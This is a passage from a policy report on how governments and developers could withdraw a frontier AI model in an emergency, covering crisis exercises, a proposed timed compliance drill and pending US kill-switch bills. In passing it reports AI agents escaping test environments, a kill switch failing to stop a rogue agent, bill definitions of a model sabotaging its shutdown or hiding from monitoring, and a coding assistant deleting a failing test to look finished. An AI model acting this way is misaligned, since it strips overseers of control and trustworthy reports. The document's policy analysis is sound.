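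Triggers are much harder to copy. Engineers can measure an outage by multiplying the number of users who lost service by the minutes it lasted, and two engineers will get the same answer. Jailbreaks have no such measure, although Anthropic's planned severity scale might eventually provide one. Until then, a two-hour deadline for reporting "serious" jailbreaks would start with a dispute over what counts as serious, like the one in June. Officials could avoid some of these disputes by using triggers that are easier to observe, such as a confirmed attack or the theft of weights.

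Telephone networks are also tied to places, so officials can shut down the cell sites around one tunnel and leave the rest of the city connected. A developer can't restrict a hosted model with that precision, as Anthropic found in June when it had to cut off everyone. An American order to withdraw a model therefore affects a hospital in Lyon in a way that an American phone shutdown doesn't. The FCC's rules don't address effects abroad, because foreign governments have little reason to care about an outage in Florida.

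The harm from withdrawing a frontier model is hard to estimate because the model has so many uses. A regulator knows what a telephone network is for and which calls matter most, but a developer may not know which customers are using its model to write advertising copy and which are using it to search for flaws in a power company's software. Procedure 303 has a milder version of this problem, since a shutdown that blocks a bomber's call also blocks 911 calls from everyone nearby. A small shutdown area and a process for restoring service limit that damage, while a model withdrawal would have to rely on a short time limit and a list of essential customers.

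To reduce that damage, developers could agree in advance to take on each other's essential customers when a model goes offline, much as phone companies do with roaming, provided that they had the computing capacity. This would work less smoothly than roaming because two models can answer the same request differently, so a hospital would have to test the substitute beforehand. The FCC required companies to test roaming before a disaster because, like Verizon, it thought they would otherwise not know what their networks could handle.

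The easiest rule to copy is the 30-minute warning to emergency call centres. When a developer withdraws a model, the start and end of the interruption are as clear as in a telephone outage, so there is no dispute about what should trigger the warning. Essential customers could register a contact and receive a call and a written message with the expected time of return and, if the government allowed it, the reason. If the developer agreed to a withdrawal request at 2 p.m. and planned to cut access at 4 p.m., these customers could have most of those two hours to switch to a fallback.

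## Joint crisis exercises

The FCC requires mobile companies to test their roaming agreements before a disaster, but AI developers and governments have no such duty to test anything together. Since 2024, officials have talked through several invented AI emergencies in tabletop exercises, but developers took part in few of them. No published exercise appears to have included a timed rehearsal of a withdrawal request with a developer's real on-call staff.

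### The two JCDC exercises

The JCDC ran the US government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents on 13 June 2024 (WaterISAC, *AI Preparedness/Resilience*, 2024). More than 50 specialists spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. CISA listed OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services among the participants, along with the FBI and the NSA. The list doesn't name Anthropic or Google, although it ends with "other leading technology firms". Cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed, according to CyberScoop (2024).

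The participants worked through an attack on a system that uses AI and practised passing information between their organisations. CISA kept the details secret at the time, but has since posted the scenario. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that Clayton Romans, the JCDC's associate director, said the exercise had helped CISA work out whom to contact at companies when an AI incident happens, and had helped companies work out whom to contact in the government.

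A list of contacts is a good result for a four-hour exercise, but it goes out of date quickly, especially after job cuts as deep as CISA's. Amazon's cloud division took part in the exercise, yet two years later Amazon brought its concerns about Fable 5 to the White House and the Treasury rather than to CISA. The exercise evidently hadn't made CISA the obvious place to call, though this doesn't prove that the contacts had lapsed.

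Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI models, hosted the second exercise later in 2024. AI companies and infrastructure operators that use AI tested a draft of the playbook that CISA published the following January. CISA counted about 150 participants across the two exercises, so the second was probably about twice as large as the first. CISA does not appear to have published the second exercise's scenario or the problems participants found in the draft, so outsiders can't tell how much the exercise improved the playbook.

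According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, both exercises were meant to explore information sharing, see how companies respond to a multi-stage AI incident, and find weaknesses in company and government plans. Restricting or withdrawing a model was not a listed objective. The exercises could also reveal little about how a company would respond to an unwelcome government request, because a company that is the victim of an attack has good reason to want the government's help.

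### Exercises without developers

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has run exercises on more extreme events. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Participants played cabinet-level members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to the President.

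In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

In every run the players wanted to shut down the systems at risk, but they thought the government was poorly equipped to do it. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, whether a targeted shutdown was possible or what it would do to the economy. They also recognised that they would need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad. Many wanted a plan, written before the crisis, for finding compromised systems and switching them off.

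The players were discussing robots and water plants, which are harder to switch off than hosted models. But nobody in the room could have said how quickly a developer would act, because 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

A later series of exercises came closer to a withdrawal request. RAND Europe, UK AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, ran one exercise in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) published the results in July in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government had funded the model's developer.

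The officials had to decide whether to act against a company they had publicly supported, which would mean admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. Governments can face commercial pressure too, although discussions of it usually focus on the developer. The officials could not assess the model independently, so they had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. Without agreed thresholds, they spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis.

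The officials discussed proposals that included restricting access to the model. In the second half, however, another developer published the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, and the government lost its leverage over FlowGPT. The officials then had to focus on protecting the systems that criminals might attack.

The AI Act gives the power of withdrawal to the European Commission, so in a real crisis a minister in Berlin or Paris who wanted FlowGPT offline would have to persuade either the developer or the AI Office. A future exercise could include AI Office staff and measure how long it takes to hand over the evidence.

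The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, ran a simulation in Washington for members and staff of two House committees. SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* describes a simulated Taiwan crisis in 2027, in which suspected Chinese hackers use AI to disrupt American ports, railways and airports. The participants had to decide which networks to defend first and how to work with the companies that run them. The article mentions no AI developer among the participants.

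Developers also rehearse on their own. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that companies including Anthropic were preparing for the aftermath of a major AI incident. The scenarios include a swarm of agents escaping from a company's test environment, according to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios but do not treat them as inevitable. The planning includes how to educate Congress afterwards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. None of these accounts mentions officials taking part.

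As a result, the officials who might ask for a model to be switched off have mostly practised separately from the developers who could do it. Private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures (Chatham House, 2026), so an official playing a developer has to guess what the company knows.

| Exercise | Date | Length | Players | Developers taking part | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
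| JCDC, first | 13 June 2024 | 4 hours | More than 50 specialists | OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others | Scenario |
| JCDC, second | Later in 2024 | Not published | Probably about 100 | AI companies, not named individually | Playbook, drawing on both exercises |
| RAND, four runs | From spring 2025 | 2 hours each | 11 to 14 in each run | None listed | Full report |
| RAND Europe, UK AISI and Mila, three sessions | Report in July 2026 | Not published | 15 to 20 officials in each session | None listed | Report |

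### What repetition adds

RAND's four runs show why one exercise isn't enough. In all four, players asked who was behind the attack and how to shut down particular systems. Only two groups discussed how the public might react, and only one pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised the telephone networks, so the government would need another way to reach companies and allies. After a single run, RAND might have missed that problem or given it too much weight. Smith and colleagues adjusted the scenario slightly between runs, which makes the comparison a little less exact. They plan to give future players some of the capabilities these players lacked, such as a quick way to trace an attack, and see whether the response improves.

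Exercises are much more regular in other fields. Every two years CISA runs Cyber Storm, in which companies and governments respond to a simulated attack on critical infrastructure. The eighth edition, in March 2022, lasted three days and involved more than 2,000 people from about 200 organisations, according to CISA (2022). Election officials hold a smaller exercise every year. The seventh, in August 2024, lasted four days, according to CISA's *Election Security Partners Host 7th Annual Tabletop the Vote Exercise for 2024* (2024).

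An organisation that takes part in such a series can check whether it has fixed the problems it found last time. The JCDC's second AI exercise partly did this by testing a draft based on the first, but there does not appear to have been a third. Two years would also be a long gap between AI exercises. Three people ran CAISI in 2026 alone, so a contact list from one exercise could be out of date by the next.

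### What a discussion can and cannot test

A tabletop exercise is a quick way to find out who believes they have authority. For example, a moderator could announce that a tester has found a serious jailbreak in a deployed model, then ask participants to write down whom they would call and who would decide what to do. If officials from the Commerce Department and the White House each name themselves as the decision-maker, the exercise has revealed the same conflict over authority that OpenAI ran into with GPT-5.6.

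A discussion can also help the two sides agree on thresholds. Officials and developers could separately score the same ten invented jailbreaks on the severity scale that Anthropic is drafting. They could then compare scores and discuss any differences without a model online or a deadline approaching.

However, participants in a tabletop exercise are senior people who have agreed to meet in person during the day. The exercise therefore doesn't test whether the person who answers a call at 3 a.m. can verify that the caller speaks for the Commerce Department, and that person may not be taking part.

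Participants also don't have to actually cut access to anything. A security chief can say that her engineers would switch off the model within the hour, and the moderator will move on. She may be right, but controls sometimes fail. Tom's Hardware mentions a start-up that had to pause testing after a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. A developer might also find that one of its cloud partners has nobody on duty who knows how to remove the model.

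Commercial pressure is even harder to reproduce. A company loses nothing by agreeing to withdraw an invented model, and its representatives will want to look responsible in front of officials. In June, by contrast, Anthropic's leaders argued with officials for hours before the order came.

### A drill that measures compliance time

A timed drill would fill much of this gap. The developer would set up a stand-in model, for example a small, old model under a new name, and offer it only to test accounts, through the same app, programming interface and cloud partners as its real models. Staff could then practice nearly every step of withdrawing a model without harming customers.

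Engineers would give the stand-in model a harmless secret, such as a password it is instructed not to reveal, and find a prompt that makes it reveal the secret. The agency would then have real evidence to send, which the developer could check. Anyone who intercepted the prompt would learn nothing dangerous.

The heads of the company and the agency would agree on a month for the drill, but only a few observers would know the day. At 3 a.m. on a Sunday, for example, an observer would give the exercise prompt to the agency's duty officer, who would have to find the right phone number, prove her identity, send the evidence and make the request. On another night that month, an observer would call the developer and pose as an official. The developer would fail that part of the drill if it cut off the stand-in target at the impostor's request, no matter how quickly it responded.

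The genuine request would have to name the stand-in model, so that nobody withdrew a real one by mistake. The developer's staff would then know it was a drill, and might respond faster or more carefully than usual. Observers would still find out whether anyone answered the phone, and whether that person had the authority to act or had to wake somebody else.

The observers would record when:

- the agency's duty officer received the prompt
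- someone at the developer answered
- the developer confirmed the caller's identity
- the agency made its request
- access ended
- access returned

Automated test accounts in several countries would send the stand-in a question every minute through each app, interface and cloud service, so observers could verify when access ended without relying on the developer. Compliance time would run from the request to the last answer to any account. If the app stopped answering after 20 minutes but one cloud service continued for three hours, the compliance time would be three hours, and the developer would know which cloud partner to contact. The record would also include how long the two sides discussed the evidence before the request.

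The drill should end only when the agency has agreed to restore access and the test accounts are getting answers again. Even a simple drill would force officials to decide who can approve restoring access to a model, which nobody had settled before the June order.

A few successful drills would prove little. A developer that would miss a two-hour target half the time still has a one in sixteen chance of passing four drills in a row. One that would miss it one time in five has about a 7 percent chance of passing all twelve monthly drills in a year. The drills should therefore take place at different hours and with different people on duty, and a single failure deserves more attention than several successes.

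The stand-in model earns no money, so the drill wouldn't test whether a company would give up revenue. A developer could also take a real model offline for ten minutes at a quiet hour, with notice to customers. A guarantee of 99.9 percent uptime allows about 43 minutes of interruption in a 30-day month, so the drill probably wouldn't breach it. Hospitals and banks could use the ten minutes to check that their fallbacks work.

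Developers may reasonably worry that officials will ask them to take models offline more often once they know it can be done in 40 minutes, though officials have known since June that a developer can do it within hours. Agencies might be reluctant too, because the drill would also time them.

Staff time is a smaller obstacle than it might seem, because the US government already runs far more sensitive live tests with a developer. In one, Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in highly secure government computer systems within hours, according to an unnamed official in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). A night-time phone call about a stand-in model is a modest request by comparison.

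The agency and the developer could publish the times and whether the impostor succeeded, while keeping the phone numbers and verification steps secret. Hospitals and banks would then have a measured figure for how much warning to expect.

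## Voluntary cooperation or a legal duty to withdraw

A drill can measure how quickly a developer could withdraw a model, but it doesn't oblige the developer to do so. Since the June 2026 order, members of Congress have proposed several bills that would give officials a power designed for AI models. Whether such a power would improve on voluntary cooperation depends largely on who decides, what counts as an emergency and how a company can object.

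### Speed, candour and flexibility

A voluntary request can be very fast when the two sides trust each other. But in June, hours of phone calls failed to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its models, and a binding letter then got them offline the same evening. Under a legal duty, officials could still call first and would need an order only if the company refused. A company that expects an order also has less reason to spend hours arguing.

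The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) also suggests that companies might get faster results by negotiating with the government, as Anthropic did with the Commerce Department, than by suing. This is probably right, since few lawsuits end within three weeks, but the advice is for a company whose model the government has already restricted.

The argument about candour is harder to answer. After the June order, policy experts warned that developers would tell the government less if their reports could lead to a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, the best-known House bill, partly addresses this. It exempts companies' nonpublic reports from freedom of information laws and requires officials setting a fine to consider whether the company reported its own violation. However, it does not prevent officials from basing a shutdown order on a company's report. The 2015 law on cyber threat information limits such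 use, so a developer might risk more by reporting a problem with its own model than by reporting a hacker.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues for flexibility in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He expects companies to do only what a government standard requires, which would create a "false baseline of safety" instead of competition to be safer. This is a good objection to detailed testing rules but a weaker one to a duty to withdraw, because companies hardly compete on how readily they switch off their own products.

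Thierer also doubts that officials could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. The attack on Hugging Face supports his view. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until a week after the attack ended, so during the attack officials would not have known which company to call, whatever their legal powers.

### Political abuse and informal pressure

Thierer thinks the government is "far more likely" to misuse a shutdown power than to use it well. A president could threaten to shut down the models of a company that had criticised him or refused a military contract. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department makes this a realistic worry.

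But officials can already apply this kind of pressure without a new law, which leaves a company with less protection. When they asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, they cited no statute, so OpenAI had no legal decision to challenge. HSF Kramer describes the government's voluntary review of new models as backed by the threat of export controls. According to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), the letter that lifted the controls on Anthropic reserved the right to reimpose them "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The letter did not define the circumstances.

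In August, senators including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner asked the administration what standards it applied when restricting a model, which agencies decided, and how a company could seek reconsideration. A statute could answer all three questions. It would reduce the risk of abuse only if it also required officials to state their reasons and let a judge review those reasons soon afterwards. The pending bills differ considerably on these requirements.

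### Competitors, revenue and customers

The main weakness of voluntary cooperation is that one company can refuse. Suppose two developers offer equally capable models that are vulnerable to the same jailbreak. If only one withdraws its model, its customers and the attackers move to the other. Adam Gleave, chief executive of the research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". A legal power would let officials order both companies to withdraw their models at the same time.

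A US order wouldn't reach a Chinese developer's servers or a model that people have already downloaded. The senators warned that unpredictable restrictions would encourage businesses to adopt Chinese models with published weights. A duty would therefore be most useful when the dangerous capability exists only in a few American models.

Commercial pressure also affects a developer with no rivals. It loses money as soon as an outage begins, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never know that an attack was avoided. Helen Toner told Axios that any check before release is likely to be rushed because companies have a strong incentive to launch fast. She would rather have outsiders assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter.

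A developer that goes offline at an official's request may owe refunds to business customers with guaranteed uptime. Spencer Fane now advises those customers to ask for lower fees during government restrictions and the right to switch to a competitor's model. If they get such terms, complying with a voluntary request will cost developers more. A legal order would give developers a better excuse for breaking a contract, but the Kill Switch Act doesn't protect them from customers' claims.

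### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a draft dated 13 July, sets out how the bill would work and matches press accounts of the introduced version on the main points.

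Within 90 days of enactment, CISA would have to write rules requiring large developers to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend accounts and shut the model down. CISA would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. The bill calls this a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", close to the term O'Brien and colleagues used for their procedure. Unlike that procedure, the bill doesn't cover who may switch off a model at night or require developers to provide a phone number.

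Under the bill, a Homeland Security Secretary who determines that a "covered incident" has occurred could order a proportionate response after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn affected users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. CISA would then verify this through an audit, an inspection or the company's data. The bill sets no deadline in hours for any of these steps and requires the company to act only "as soon as practicable".

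A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the order arrived at noon on a Monday and the company used its full 48 hours, the Secretary would have until noon the following Monday to reply. If the Secretary did not reply by then, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule and no end date for the order.

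The bill might not have covered either of the summer's two best-known cases. Covered incidents include a model sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct, but only if they happen outside structured testing. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak in tests, so it would probably not have qualified. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the Hugging Face attack might not have either, because it began during an evaluation.

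But a covered incident also includes any case outside testing in which a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, with no minimum level of harm. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make its work seem finished might count. A hostile Secretary could find such an incident at almost any developer, and would be restrained mainly by the requirement that the response be proportionate.

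A company is covered only if the model cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earned at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this test exempts models in the year they are released. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025, so officials could not order its withdrawal before January 2027. CISA could correct this when it revises the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days and then every year. The test also covers only models that a company offers through a hosted service or programming interface, so it does not cover downloaded copies.

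The fine for defying an order could reach $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. For a developer that only just meets the revenue test, $20 million is about 15 days' income from the model. But a model that earns more than $7.3 billion a year brings in more than $20 million a day, so its developer could pay the maximum fine and still profit from keeping it online. The Attorney General could also sue, and a company would find a judge's order much harder to ignore. Another clause excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. A developer whose off switch failed during an emergency might therefore escape a fine, which is a good reason to require drills as well.

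### Other proposals

The FRONTIER Act, a broader House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let officials act before any harm occurred. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office. The power extends to models a company uses only internally, so it might cover agents that escape from a test. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* puts the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. *The FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) defines "imminent" only as "present or impending", which gives little guidance about a danger two weeks away.

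In September, Senate negotiators including Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a third approach, in which developers would have a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and the government could block the release of unsafe models, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The talks were about release, so it is unclear whether this power would apply to models already in use. The Commerce Department could also send its own auditors to test the products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

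Another draft bill is close to what Anthropic wants. Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, which relays reports by Reuters and Politico, says that under this draft only a judge could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing their evaluation. As described, this rule would let an evaluator who found the danger in the first week of a two-month review wait until the end to report it.

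| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Timing | Appeal or other check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Covered incident outside testing | Homeland Security Secretary | "As soon as practicable" | Reconsideration, then appeals court, with the order in force | Up to $20 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Commerce Secretary | Provisional order possible before the full finding | Written finding | Civil or criminal |
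| Senate proposal | "Unsafe" model, not yet defined | Federal government, exact structure undecided | Undecided | Challenge in federal court | Undecided |
| Draft bill reflecting Anthropic's proposals | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Judge, at Commerce's request | Evaluators report within 72 hours of finishing | Judge decides first | Contempt of court, as with any court order |

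The criminal penalties in the second row come from WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require sellers of advanced models to build in a kill switch, but would leave the decision to use it with companies, not officials. He asked the Senate to pass the bill without a vote on 16 September, and Rand Paul objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. A cost threshold like the one in Lieu's bill would exempt most such software, although the frontier model it relies on might still go offline. Kennedy's bill would ensure that companies are able to shut down their models, but it would not reduce the commercial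 pressure to keep them running.

### What the developers want

Amodei argued shortly before the June order that the government should be able to block or reverse a deployment when outside assessments showed unacceptable risks. Anthropic was more specific about who should decide in a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, on 15 October. According to Reuters, it wrote that officials should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk. It opposed requiring kill switches for whole models, preferring to disable a misbehaving agent or cut off a particular customer.

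Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if the danger is immediate. Such an order normally lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it, so one issued on 12 June would have expired on 26 June, five days before Fable 5 returned. A judge would also have asked for written evidence, which the government never gave Anthropic. But judges know little about jailbreaks, and a judge ruling urgently at night would probably defer to the officials.

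Targeted cut-offs make sense when the danger comes from one agent or one customer, such as the telecommunications company that Anthropic cut off before June. They fail once a jailbreak is public, because anyone can use it and a banned user can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. Anthropic could instead disable one capability for all users and keep most of the model running. But a developer that has never tested a full shutdown can't rely on one if the narrower measure fails.

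OpenAI has been less definite about withdrawal. It has asked for a repeatable release process and would welcome a duty to report incidents, but a company could support both and still oppose a power to switch off its models. More generally, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that it is unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

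### The bills' prospects

None of these proposals has passed either chamber. Lieu's bill is in the House Homeland Security Committee, and the FRONTIER Act was pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before its term ends in early January; otherwise he would have to reintroduce it. He will have more influence by then because House Democrats elected him caucus chair in November.

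Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore the support of at least four Republicans. President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules because he considered existing powers adequate. Overriding a veto would take at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counts 11 co-sponsors from both parties for the FRONTIER Act, far fewer than the votes it would need.

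The parties also disagree about state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Trahan proposed in November to keep state laws that protect people better than the federal one, and Lieu has said he would reject a federal standard that states could not exceed. A broad enough ban might stop California from adopting the emergency shutdown power that its government has proposed.

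### A worked example

Suppose a security firm tells an agency that criminals are using a hosted model to attack hospitals' payment systems. Officials think there is a 10 percent chance that the report is right. If so, the attackers do $20 million of damage every hour the model is online. Withdrawing the model costs its users and developer $1 million an hour.

If leaving the model online has a 10 percent chance of causing $20 million in harm each hour, the expected harm is $2 million an hour. Withdrawal costs $1 million an hour, so it is worthwhile. At a 3 percent chance, the expected harm is only $0.6 million an hour, and withdrawal costs more than it saves. The break-even point is 5 percent.

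Officials could instead ask the developer to block security-related requests. Suppose this costs $0.1 million an hour and halves the harm. The table shows the expected harm plus the cost of the measure for each hour.

| Chance the report is right | Leave online | Restrict | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 million | $1.1 million | $1 million |
| 3% | $0.6 million | $0.4 million | $1 million |

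At 3 percent, the restriction prevents $0.3 million of harm and costs $0.1 million. It is the best choice between 1 and 9 percent, and at 10 percent it is almost as good as withdrawal. Since early reports are usually uncertain, a developer that can restrict its model precisely will often not need to withdraw it.

Now suppose experts need six hours to find out whether the report is right. If the report has a 10 percent chance of being right, keeping the model online until they finish costs $12 million on average, and withdrawing it at once costs $6 million. If the law required a judge's approval before withdrawal, a six-hour hearing would add $6 million to the expected cost. If the developer restricted the model during the hearing, the expected cost would be $6.6 million, only $0.6 million more than withdrawing it at once. A law could let officials order a restriction at once and require a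 judge's approval for anything more.

Restoring access promptly matters even more, so a deadline for lifting an order is worth at least as much as a deadline for obeying one. There is a 90 percent chance that the experts will clear the model, in which case each further hour offline costs $1 million with no benefit. If restoring access takes longer than about six hours and 40 minutes after the experts finish, withdrawing the model was worse than leaving it online. A delay of 18½ days, as with Fable 5, would add about $400 million to the expected cost of a withdrawal that saves $6 million during the review. The restriction would remain worthwhile with a delay of up to 60 hours.

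False alarms lower the chance that any one report is right. Suppose there are 100 reports in a year, each takes six hours to review, and three are right. If a tester spends the first hour on a quick check that dismisses 70 of the 97 false reports and none of the correct ones, 30 reports remain, each with a 10 percent chance of being right.

| Response to 100 reports | Harm | Cost of outages or restrictions | Total |
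|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model online | $360 million | None | $360 million |
| Withdraw it every time | None | $600 million | $600 million |
| Restrict it every time | $180 million | $60 million | $240 million |
| Check for an hour, then withdraw it for the remaining 30 | $60 million | $150 million | $210 million |

The hour-long check does better than every other policy in the table, even though the model stays online during it. This holds only if the tester never dismisses a real attack. If she missed one of the three attacks, it would cause another $100 million of harm, and the check would be worse than restricting the model every time.

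The 10 percent chance used in these sums is a guess, and in June the government and Anthropic would have guessed very differently. The sums also leave out the possibility that attackers would switch to another model. If they could still do half as much damage with it, withdrawal would prevent only $10 million an hour, and the break-even chance would double to 10 percent. Some harms don't fit into an hourly rate either. Officials may reasonably withdraw a model over a one in a thousand chance that it is helping someone make a pathogen, because finishing the review would not reverse an epidemic.

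The harm from an outage varies over time. The first hour may be the worst if a hospital has no fallback, and an hour's warning might prevent most of the damage. Withdrawing the model also takes it away from security teams using it to stop the same attackers.

The calculation also adds up losses that fall on different people. The developer loses the revenue, while the hospitals and their patients suffer the attack. A developer that counted only its own losses might keep the model online even if the report were 90 percent likely to be right, unless it expected the hospitals to sue. Officials are biased toward withdrawal, because an agency that orders a needless outage pays none of the $1 million an hour, but the public will blame it for an attack it failed to stop.
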